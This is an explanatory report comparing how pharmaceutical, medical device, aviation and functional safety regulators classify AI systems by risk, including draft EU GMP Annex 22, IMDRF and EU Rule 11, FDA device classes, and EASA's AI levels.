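Hardware can also affect a model's answers. Yuan, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% with the type and number of processors and the batch size, even with random choice switched off. A manufacturer that wanted repeatable answers would have to control the servers as well as the model, and treat a new graphics card as a change to the system.

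So a frozen language model can pass the third and fourth questions. It would still fail under the draft as written, which excludes language models by name. The draft presents that exclusion as a consequence of its two general rules, but it doesn't follow from them for a model served in this way.

Drapeau describes validation as a claim about continuity, in which test results stay meaningful because the system in use is sufficiently connected to the one the company tested. If the rule is meant to protect that continuity, a frozen, repeatable language model goes a long way towards satisfying it. Investigators can also rerun an old input to see exactly what the reviewer saw, and after an update they can attribute any difference in the answer to the update.

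### What repeatability leaves open

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. A classifier that labels every vial intact is deterministic, but it misses every damaged one. If one model misjudges the same 2 deviation reports in every 100, and another varies in its wording but misjudges only 1 in 1,000, only the first is allowed under the fourth question, despite having 20 times the error rate.

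Even a deterministic classifier may call the same vial cracked the first time and intact the second, because two photographs of it will differ a little in angle and light. A company would have to send the same vials past the camera repeatedly to find out how often this happens. Manufacturers already deal with this kind of variation. Drapeau's example is a potency test that uses living cells. Its results vary by nature, and laboratories control it with acceptance criteria and monitoring.

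Drapeau considers variable output only part of the difficulty with language models and thinks four of the draft's other requirements cause more trouble. A manufacturer cannot inspect the enormous training set of a bought-in model, so it cannot prove that the set excludes its test cases. A model's explanation of its own answer is also generated output, and may not describe how the model reached that answer. The probability a model assigns to the next word does not measure how likely the statement is to be true. A supplier that hosts the model may also change it without the manufacturer noticing.

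These are better grounds for caution than determinism, but some can be at least partly addressed. The draft allows test data to be collected after training, so a manufacturer could download a model, freeze it, and test it only on deviations that happened afterwards. Some of those would closely resemble older cases, but the reports themselves could not have been in the training data. Downloading the model also prevents the supplier from changing it unannounced. Confidence is easier to assess when the model chooses among three risk ratings than when it writes a page of free text, because the manufacturer can check how often the ratings at each confidence level are right. The explanation problem is harder, and freezing the model or making its output repeatable does not solve it.

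### Exclusion or judgement by use

The draft gives no reason for the exclusion, but regulators' comments elsewhere suggest one. An inspector can check fairly quickly whether a model is frozen and repeatable. Judging a model by its use would mean relying on each company's own risk assessment, and companies have an interest in the result. *Innovating Regulation*, Potter's summary of an April 2026 panel, reports that Kevin O'Donnell, an Irish inspector, criticised assessments that people carry out to reach a predetermined result. The agencies did not vet the summary.

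Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The case supports the inspectors' worry that human review can fail in practice. It also shows that a regulator can act against such a failure under existing rules, without banning a type of model.

ISPE argues that the exclusion isn't based on risk. It wants manufacturers to be allowed to use adaptive, probabilistic and generative models in critical work if they evaluate them rigorously and justify the choice. It also objects to dividing uses into critical and non-critical, and would instead build on international guidance on drug quality, which already sorts process models into three levels of impact on the product. At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations likewise asked regulators to allow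 language models in critical uses under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators took no position, according to EMA (2026).

Industry is right that a model's type is a poor guide to the harm it can do, but its proposal is weaker on what evidence would be enough. ISPE suggests measuring whether generated text is relevant and coherent, but an assessment can be both and still omit an important fact, such as that the cold store reached 14 degrees. ISPE also suggests the Brier score, which is more useful because it compares a model's predicted probabilities with what happened. It works only where someone can later establish the right answer.

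In an interview for *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said the drafters would decide whether the text could move away from distinguishing deterministic from probabilistic models and towards a model's impact on products and patients, and how companies can reduce the risks. That change would bring the annex closer to the FDA's process-risk approach and leave inspectors with more to judge in each case.

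### The 2026 workshop and the final text

EMA held a workshop on this choice on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry bodies, although EMA had also invited academics and other regulators.

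Many of the questions concerned guardrails, which are controls around a model that block or flag bad output. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the workshop's public page, asks how reliably guardrails can prevent or catch invented data and wrong recommendations, and what evidence would justify relying on them. Other questions from EMA cover what should happen when a guardrail fails, how much human oversight a company still needs with guardrails in place, how to keep them effective after the model changes, and who can audit guardrails that run on a supplier's servers.

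EMA asked two questions about the limits of judging a model by its use. The first was whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient. The second was whether the effort needed to control a generative model could become so disproportionate or impractical that a company should not use the model for certain critical functions. Proportionality normally means testing a riskier system more, but here the amount of testing needed could be a reason to choose a simpler system. A company would then reject a language model for one job because controlling it there would take too much effort, but could still use the same model for another.

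EMA said it expected a report from the workshop, and Drapeau still described it as expected in August. The timetable for the annex has also slipped. In February, EMA told industry that it had received about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final document by the end of 2026. By June, it expected to publish in early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on data and AI. *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that the inspectors' work plan is to send a final text to the European Commission by the end of 2026, which is compatible with publication in early 2027. EMA also plans to align the annex with general guidance on good machine learning practice, which it has not yet published.

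## Medical devices: risk classes based on harm to patients

Medical device regulators set the risk class mainly by how ill the patient is, what the software contributes to care, and what harm a wrong output could cause, rather than by the type of model.

Four schemes matter most for software. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, publishes a matrix with Categories I to IV. The FDA has Classes I to III, and the EU has Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical software, has Classes A to C. These similar labels have different effects. An FDA or EU class determines how much outside review a device needs before it goes on sale, while an IEC 62304 class determines how much engineering work the manufacturer must do and document. The IMDRF categories have no legal force of their own.

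A program that flags suspected stroke shows how the schemes differ. It analyses a brain scan as soon as the scanner finishes and sends an alert to a specialist's phone if it finds signs of a blocked artery. A radiologist still reads every scan in the usual order. The alert's value is the time it saves, because brain tissue keeps dying while the artery is blocked.

### The IMDRF matrix

IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers software that has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a physical device. Each product's risk category depends on the patient's condition and the role of the software's output.

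A condition is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. It is serious if accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary procedures such as biopsies, or if timely treatment is important to limit irreversible effects, but there is normally time to notice a mistake. A non-serious condition develops slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

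Software treats or diagnoses if its output leads to immediate or near-term action. It drives clinical management if it guides the next test or treatment, which includes triage (deciding which patients to see first). It informs clinical management if it offers options or background information and triggers no immediate action.

| Role of the output | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
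|---|---|---|---|
| **Informs care** | I | I | II |
| **Drives care** | I | II | III |
| **Treats or diagnoses** | II | III | IV |

IMDRF's examples for Category IV, which has the highest impact, include a program that maps the structure of a skin lesion to diagnose whether it is malignant. Another of its examples, a program that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth to supplement the other information a doctor uses, is in Category III. The stroke program is also in Category III, because triage counts as driving care. If the manufacturer sold the same image analysis to tell doctors whether a stroke came from a clot or a bleed, so that they could choose a treatment, it would be in Category IV.

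Software intended for several conditions takes the highest category that applies. If untrained people use software for a serious condition without specialist support, IMDRF treats the condition as critical. The category does not depend on the technology, so a fixed formula and a neural network with the same intended use receive the same category. Many countries adopt or adapt IMDRF's frameworks in their own rules, according to APACMed (2025), an Asia-Pacific industry association.

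The matrix grades the patient's condition, which is not always a good guide to the harm a wrong output could do. IMDRF puts a program that calculates mealtime insulin doses in Category II because diabetes does not normally call for urgent treatment. But too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours, even in a patient whose diabetes was stable.

### A fuller description of software risk

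In January 2025, IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplemented the matrix without adding new categories. It also covers software inside physical devices. Manufacturers describe the medical problem, the setting, how the software works and how it will change, and then consider how each feature could lead to harm.

IMDRF distinguishes four degrees of autonomy. Software may affect care without a user intervening, do so only for certain results, act under the supervision of someone who can stop it, or give a user something to consider. IMDRF treats whether the software learns by itself and whether the user or the manufacturer controls updates as separate features. This avoids the problem in ISPE's 2022 maturity model, which used "autonomy" to mean self-updating.

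Human review can miss a program's errors if the reviewer sees only the cases it flags. In one of IMDRF's examples, a program searches health records for adults who may have prediabetes. A clinician reviews only the patients above a risk threshold, so the review catches false alarms but not missed cases. The harm is limited because prediabetes is rarely urgent and routine care offers other chances to find it. The stroke program has the same gap, but a stroke is much more urgent. A specialist looks at flagged scans at once, but a scan with a missed stroke stays in the queue with the others.

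Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability, but IMDRF notes that there is no broad agreement on how to estimate the probability that software will fail. It suggests setting that probability to 1 and estimating the rest from other factors if possible:

P(harm) = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) = 1 × P(harm given failure)

Suppose that one in 20 patients whose stroke the program missed would suffer avoidable harm. The manufacturer would use 1/20 to choose the tier, without multiplying it by an optimistic guess at the software's failure rate, such as one in 1,000 scans. Even for a trained classifier, using the error rate measured on a test set would be circular, because the tier is meant to determine how much testing the manufacturer needs to do to establish that rate.

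IMDRF also recommends choosing the category before adding safeguards. Otherwise, a manufacturer could claim a low category based on safeguards that no one has tested yet. In the 2025 document, IMDRF says that features can interact and carry unequal weight, but it does not say how to combine them, so two assessors could agree on every feature and still choose different tiers.

### Classes that decide outside review

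In the United States, a device's class depends on which controls are enough to give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. For Class I, general controls such as registration and complaint handling are enough, and most devices can go on sale without FDA review. Class II adds special controls for each device type. Most Class II devices that need review go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Class III includes devices that sustain life or pose the greatest risks. These generally need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show safety and effectiveness directly, usually with clinical trials.

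If a device has no earlier product to match and its risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route, which creates a new device type that later products can cite. The FDA used this route in February 2018 to authorise stroke-flagging software from Viz.ai, and put the new type in Class II. By the FDA's definition, this software works alongside ordinary care and does not remove any scan from the reading queue. The type also has its own special controls, which the Class II label does not specify. They require evidence that the triage is effective, such as specialists seeing urgent scans sooner, and enough test cases from important patient groups and kinds of scan to estimate performance for each.

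Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules* explains that EU requirements become stricter as a device's class rises. Makers of Class I software can generally declare conformity themselves. Devices in the higher classes need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks conformity before sale.

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation sets the risk classes for software. In the version in force in early December 2026, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in Class IIa by default. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious decline in health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they could cause death or an irreversible decline. Software that monitors bodily processes is in Class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate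 danger. All other software is in Class I, but the law firm Gleiss Lutz says virtually no medical device software falls into that class.

A literal reading of Rule 11 could put the stroke program in Class III, because a decision based on a missed alert could contribute to a death. EU guidance, first issued in 2019, instead uses a table modelled on the IMDRF matrix. Under that table, software that drives care in a critical condition is in Class IIb.

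### Classes that decide engineering work

Under IEC 62304, the manufacturer assumes that the software will fail and classifies it by the worst injury it could contribute to, after accounting for safeguards outside the software. In the version amended in 2015, Class A means that no unacceptable risk remains. Class B means that an unacceptable risk remains but the possible injury is not serious. Class C means that death or serious injury is possible.

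Every class requires a development plan, written requirements, testing of the finished software, and control of changes and known problems. Class B adds a documented architecture and tests of the parts, separately and together. Class C adds a detailed design for each unit and further checks on the code. A manufacturer can put parts of one program in different classes if it can justify the separation, so a screen for changing the font size might require less work than the code that sends alerts.

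A Class C rating does not require an outside reviewer, though a regulator may examine the resulting documents as part of its own review. It also doesn't guarantee good medical evidence. Like GAMP's design and code reviews, a detailed design shows how the program runs a neural network but reveals little about whether the network can find strokes in elderly patients. Testing that requires labelled scans and, depending on the claim, a clinical study.

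### The stroke program under all four schemes

| Scheme | What decides the result | Likely result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDRF matrix | Patient's condition and role of the output | Category III | No direct legal duty |
| FDA class | Controls needed for this type of device | Class II | Special controls and usually a 510(k) review |
| EU Rule 11 | Harm that resulting decisions could cause | Class IIb under the guidance; Class III on a literal reading | Assessment by a notified body |
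| IEC 62304 | Worst injury after safeguards outside the software | Class C, though a manufacturer might argue for a lower class | Design, testing and records for software development |

The FDA and EU classes measure different things, so the FDA's result is not necessarily more lenient. The FDA put the program in Class II because it judged that special controls could manage the risk, not because a missed stroke would do only moderate harm.

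The IEC 62304 result is the most open to dispute. Class C is the safer choice because people tend to over-rely on automated output, which is known as automation bias. If staff start to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that a scan can wait, the program could delay treatment. The manufacturer could argue that the radiologist is an outside safeguard, since someone reads every scan anyway and a missed alert leaves the patient no worse off than before the hospital bought the program. That argument holds only if staff keep working as they did before.

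If the manufacturer marketed the program for choosing a stroke treatment, the tiers could change without any change to the code. The IMDRF category would rise from III to IV, and the EU class would rise to III under the guidance. The FDA's triage definition would no longer fit, so the manufacturer would need another regulatory route and different evidence. The IEC 62304 class might stay at C.

### Changes authorised in advance

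Regulators review a particular version of a device, and a significant change can require a new submission. This is awkward for AI because a manufacturer may want to retrain a model every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the regulator authorise specified future changes when it reviews the original device. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve these plans.

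The FDA expects a plan for an AI device to describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker of the stroke program, for example, might plan to add support for another company's scanner. It would specify how many scans it will collect from the new machine, how experts will label them, which scans it will hold back for testing, and what sensitivity the new version must reach on both old and new scanners. The manufacturer can release the retrained model without another submission only if it passes these tests.

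A plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer can describe in advance. "Improve the model as new data arrives" would give a reviewer little to assess. This limit matters for products built on another company's language model. If that company can replace the model without notice, the device manufacturer cannot say beforehand what will change or promise to test it before patients are affected. A plan should also keep the device within its intended use, so the stroke program's maker could not use one to turn alerts into treatment recommendations.

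Ten small permitted updates may together produce a model quite unlike the original. If the manufacturer checks each update against the same test scans, it may also gradually tune the model to those scans. US law addresses part of this problem by requiring a competitor seeking 510(k) clearance to compare its product with the earlier device as it was before any changes under the plan, so that accumulated changes don't become the baseline for the next product.

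IMDRF (2025) published a draft that September on the principles, elements, benefits and challenges of these plans, which could help regulators in other countries use them in similar ways. The EU's AI Act has a related provision for systems that keep learning after sale. If the provider determined a change in advance and documented it for the original assessment, the change does not count as a substantial modification and so does not require a new assessment.

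### Decision support and open-ended tools

Some clinical software has no device class in the United States because the law does not treat it as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns of such signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
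3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software to diagnose or treat a patient.

The stroke program fails the first condition because it analyses scans. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out this exclusion, which applies no matter how clearly a program explains its results.

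On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 interpretation of the conditions with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the earlier version added limits that Congress had not written into the law. Under the 2022 version, software generally had to offer a clinician more than one option. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

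The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote innovation in AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance does not specifically mention AI. They also found it unusual that the FDA made such changes without first seeking public comment.

A language model that drafts a suggested diagnosis for a doctor from a patient's notes could qualify for the exemption, though the fourth condition would be the hardest to meet. The software might link each statement to the relevant test result or guideline, so that the doctor could check the evidence even if the model's explanation of its reasoning was unreliable. But the links would not reveal what the draft had left out, such as a drug allergy.

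Exempt software can reach doctors without any device review, while the manufacturer of non-exempt software may have to show the FDA special-control testing and equivalence to an earlier device. A change in the software's input or in how it presents its reasons can change whether it is exempt, even if the harm from a wrong recommendation stays the same. Tools for patients are generally regulated, according to CITI Program, a provider of research training.

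The FDA also loosened its ties to the IMDRF framework that week. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices. That guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics still hosts, built on IMDRF's definitions and risk matrix.

Device classes work poorly for generative tools with open-ended uses because a device's class depends on its intended use. IMDRF defines intended use as the manufacturer's objective intent, as shown by its specifications, instructions and other information. A general chatbot whose supplier does not offer it for medical purposes would normally fall outside the device rules, even if thousands of people ask it about chest pain. The AI Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind such tools.

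Once a manufacturer claims a medical purpose, vague wording becomes a problem. IMDRF advises against overly general or open-ended descriptions of intended use, and its sample statement names the condition, patients, users, setting, inputs and outputs. Under the 2014 matrix, an assistant sold to answer "any clinical question" could fall into Category IV, because some of those questions would be about diagnosing critically ill patients. Narrowing the claim to, say, summarising notes on stable asthma would lower the category. The manufacturer would then need to show that the tool stays within that use, because a sentence in the manual won't stop a language model from suggesting a treatment for stroke.

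### From device class to high-risk AI in the EU

The AI Act's high-risk classification depends partly on the device class. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU product laws, and if those laws require a third-party assessment. The device regulations are among those laws (Annex I, Section A). AI software in Class IIa or above needs assessment by a notified body, so it is also high-risk under the Act. The stroke program would be high-risk whether Rule 11 put it in Class IIb or III.

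High-risk status adds duties on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, many of which resemble existing device requirements. Some companies had hoped that the Act would leave medical devices to the device rules, but Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that a political agreement on 7 May 2026 decided against this. The same agreement exempted industrial AI, according to *AI Act deal lands* (2026) by MedTech Europe, which had campaigned for devices to follow a single set of rules.

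The agreement became the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, dated 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The high-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

A separate proposal could change this again before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device regulations and moving them from Section A to Section B of Annex I. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply directly to AI devices. The EU could still write similar requirements into the device rules. CPME's *Proposed amendments to the Commission's Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026) quotes the Commission's reason, which is that applying both sets of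 rules could create overlaps and "stifle innovation".

The same proposal would rewrite Rule 11. A Commission official told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that the aim is to match the IMDRF matrix more closely and avoid high classes for software that has little effect on patients. She added that putting a matrix into legal wording is "very complicated". Lawyers disagree about how much would change. Crowell & Moring expect lower classes for some software and less work for notified bodies, while Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* says that almost all device software would stay in Class IIa or above. COCIR, a trade association for medical imaging and health technology, complains in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" remain too open to interpretation.

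One disputed word in Rule 11 could decide whether a program falls in Class IIa or Class I. Software that moved from Class IIa to Class I would generally no longer need a notified body. Without a required third-party assessment, it would also no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1).

Neither the new Rule 11 nor the move to Section B was law in early December 2026. The European Parliament's public health committee had just adopted its position, which largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Parliament and the EU's member governments still had to agree on a final text.

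### Does the class show how good the evidence is?

Recalls of AI devices in the United States suggest that the strength of evidence varies a lot within one risk class, even though a higher class should mean stronger evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, examined recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recall events. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delayed or lost functions.

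MedTech Dive reports that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and that devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Tinglong Dai, who led the study, said the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. Most of the AI devices had come through the 510(k) route, which does not require prospective studies in patients, as the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* points out. One Class II program can therefore reach hospitals with a clinical study behind it, and another with only technical tests.

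The study does not show that missing clinical validation caused the recalls. Hospitals may use some devices far more than others, which gives faults more chances to appear. A recall also shows only that someone found a problem and acted on it, so a badly monitored device could have faults but no recalls. The number of recalls depends on how they are counted, because one fault can produce several recall numbers and one recall can cover several devices. The letter counts recall numbers and devices separately and uses a survival curve to show how long devices went without a recall. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's figures.

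*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) later found a similar pattern among 903 authorised devices, with recalls more likely where information about supporting clinical studies was missing. A study may still have been done in those cases, but a hospital has no information about it to check. The paper also estimated that devices with incorrect-use problems had 3.33 times the hazard of recall, meaning the rate at which recalls occur over time. The 95% interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to a very large one.

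Neither study directly tests whether Class III devices have better evidence than Class II devices. To do so, researchers would need to compare the evidence across classes while adjusting for device type, age and amount of use. A hospital choosing a stroke program can at least avoid treating "Class II" as a measure of accuracy. It can ask whether the manufacturer tested the program on patients like the hospital's, with the same scanners, and whether specialists reached those patients sooner.

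## Aviation and functional safety: combining machine authority with severity

Aviation regulators, like device regulators, start from the harm a failure could cause. For AI, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also considers how much authority the machine has. In functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with safety controls for machinery, engineers consider whether they know how to check the technology. Using two such criteria requires a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can change which system gets the most testing.

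### Development assurance levels

Before engineers design an aircraft system, they list its functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped, or went wrong without anyone noticing. The worst credible effect determines the function's development assurance level (DAL), from A to E. If software showed both pilots the same wrong altitude in cloud, the aircraft might hit the ground, so displaying altitude is a level A function. Software that plays films on the seat backs is normally level E. *Bounding the Black Box* notes that the software's level follows from this analysis of the wider system.

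The level then determines how much of DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, a developer must satisfy.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | What tests of the code must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to cope | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of each decision |
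| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work or some discomfort | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Independence means that someone other than the developer does the checking. Level C has more than twice as many objectives as Level D. Moving from Level B to Level A adds only two objectives but increases the number that need an independent check by 12.

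As an example of the last column, suppose a line of code retracts the landing gear if the pilot has moved the lever and the aircraft is off the ground. At level C, a test has to run that line. At level B, the tests must include a case where the gear retracts and one where it stays down. At level A, they must also show that changing only the lever or only the ground sensor reading can each change the result, which takes at least three tests.

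Like GAMP's code reviews, these measures reveal little about a neural network. Processing a single photograph of a runway can execute nearly every line of the program, because the network performs the same multiplications on every image.

Regulators also limit how often failures may happen. On large aircraft, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. But engineers don't calculate the software's share of that figure. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper on future AI rules, explains that only hardware counts as failing at random. For software, regulators accept that a recognised development process makes serious errors unlikely enough.

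*Bounding the Black Box* cites aviation as proof that complex systems can have verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds. That is true of aircraft equipment as a whole, but "level A" is not a measured failure rate for the code. Testers can measure a trained model's error rate, but no practical amount of testing could show that it is as low as one in a billion.

### EASA's AI levels

In the second issue of its concept paper, published in March 2024, EASA classifies AI systems by how authority is divided between the system and its user. Authority here means the ability to make decisions without the other's approval.

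| AI level | What the system does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Sorts incoming information for a pilot |
| 1B: assistance | Helps the user choose what to do | Full | Suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | Lands the aircraft, while the pilot can break off the landing |
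| 2B: collaboration | Makes some decisions itself, though the user can step in on any action | Partial | Shares tasks with the pilot as a virtual co-pilot |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; the user can override it for safety, after an alert | Limited | Flies one of a fleet of drones that one operator oversees |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | Flies a drone that nobody supervises |

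EASA (2026) also describes a Level 0 for software that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision.

If a system meets the description of several levels, the highest applies, and an applicant who is unsure should assume the higher one. The level stays fixed during a flight, so an AI system that can land the aircraft is at Level 2A even while it is only displaying the weather.

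To avoid rating a system too high, applicants should classify it by the main tasks it shares with the user, not by each small function inside it. For example, software that sharpens a camera image runs without the pilot's approval, but no one expects the pilot to supervise it. If applicants counted such functions, an ordinary display could end up at Level 3.

This scale measures action autonomy, and a high AI level does not necessarily mean that a failure would be serious. EASA points out that even a Level 1A system can be safety-critical. A display that highlights a taxiway as if it were the runway makes no decision, but a pilot who trusts it could land on the taxiway.

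### How the levels select the evidence

EASA keeps the two levels separate, and an applicant checks each objective in a long list against both. The AI level determines whether an objective applies, since some start at 1A and others at 1B, 2A or 2B. The assurance level determines whether the applicant must meet the objective, must meet it with an independent check, or can choose whether to meet it. Some objectives may therefore not apply to a pilot's aid because it never acts by itself, but its low AI level does not reduce its assurance level.

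Every applicant has to describe the application and assess its safety, security and ethical effects in full. The amount of other work, including "learning assurance", varies. Learning assurance extends conventional checks on software development to the data and the training.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) sets out what EASA asks of developers here: a numerical limit on how far performance could fall on new data, and evidence that the model is stable throughout its operational design domain, the documented range of conditions in which it will work. Because no finite set of tests can cover every possible input, researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove mathematically ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. One was that the networks would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and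 approaching.

Proof suits ACAS Xu because each network takes only a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. An engineer can use those numbers to define "straight ahead and approaching" exactly. Defining "a runway in fog" in terms of millions of pixels is much harder, so a camera system will still depend heavily on test images.

If an applicant can't fully meet the objectives for learning assurance or explainability, EASA allows extra protection to cover the remaining risk. For example, a monitor might check the model's output and switch to a conventional backup if the output looks wrong. EASA expects applicants to need such protection more often at higher AI levels and in more critical functions. An applicant can't use this protection to make up for an incomplete safety assessment.

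EASA also says it will initially accept AI components on aircraft only if none of their parts is at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, where a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, the highest level it will accept is D. Engineers can sometimes give a conventional component a lower level because an independent component would catch its failure, but EASA does not allow this inside AI components. A runway-highlighting display might be acceptable if pilots used it only in clear weather and an error would cause no more than a major failure. If pilots relied on it in fog and an error could cause a crash, EASA would not accept it yet, even though pilots make every decision.

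This limit resembles draft Annex 22's exclusion of language models from critical work, but EASA explains its limit. The industry has little experience with EASA's guidance, and there are no accepted ways yet to meet some objectives at the highest levels. EASA plans to reconsider the limit once there is more experience, so applicants know what would have to change.

### Where the European rules stood in 2026

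The concept paper is not binding. EASA based its rulemaking on the paper's second issue, according to the project's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. On 10 November 2025, EASA published the first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which would create detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, NPA 2025-07 covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from data. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to fit this general framework into the rules for particular parts of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the first proposal closed in March. As of 10 September, EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

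On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3. EASA (2026) says it also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. The public had until 12 August to comment.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the new issue's opening chapters, describes a change that could lower the assurance level by one step for an AI system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall. An EASA board would decide each case, and the reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures. There is a good argument for this, because a regulator that counts only the accidents a device might cause could keep out one that would prevent more. But the applicant would need less evidence at the lower level, so EASA would have to be sure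 of the claimed benefit first. The summary also mentions "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data. These could supply some of the evidence if the system had no control over the flight.

### Functional safety: can engineers check the technology?

A light curtain that stops a factory press when a worker's hand breaks the beam performs a safety function. IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard, gives each such function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, depending on how much risk the function has to remove. The standard's methods assume that engineers can specify what the controls should do and trace that specification into the design. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, provides guidance, but no requirements, for controls that include AI.

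TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by what the AI does in relation to the safety function. The examples below are hypothetical uses of AI around the same press.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A camera model stops the press when it detects a hand |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A model checks the light curtain for signs of wear |
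| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system, with the same split over automatic decisions | A model helps write the control program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A scheduling model speeds up work, so hands reach towards the press more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A model forecasts steel orders on a separate computer |

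It then sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and suitable ways to check them. For Class III, no one knows a sufficient set of properties and methods. A short decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might be Class I, while a deep network that recognises hands would probably be Class II at best.

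The two answers together determine what to do. Class I technology can follow existing standards in any role, and Class II technology needs extra methods if it could affect the safety function. There is no recognised way to reduce risk sufficiently when Class III technology is used at levels A1 to C, so in practice its owner would have to isolate it (usage level D), replace it or wait for better methods.

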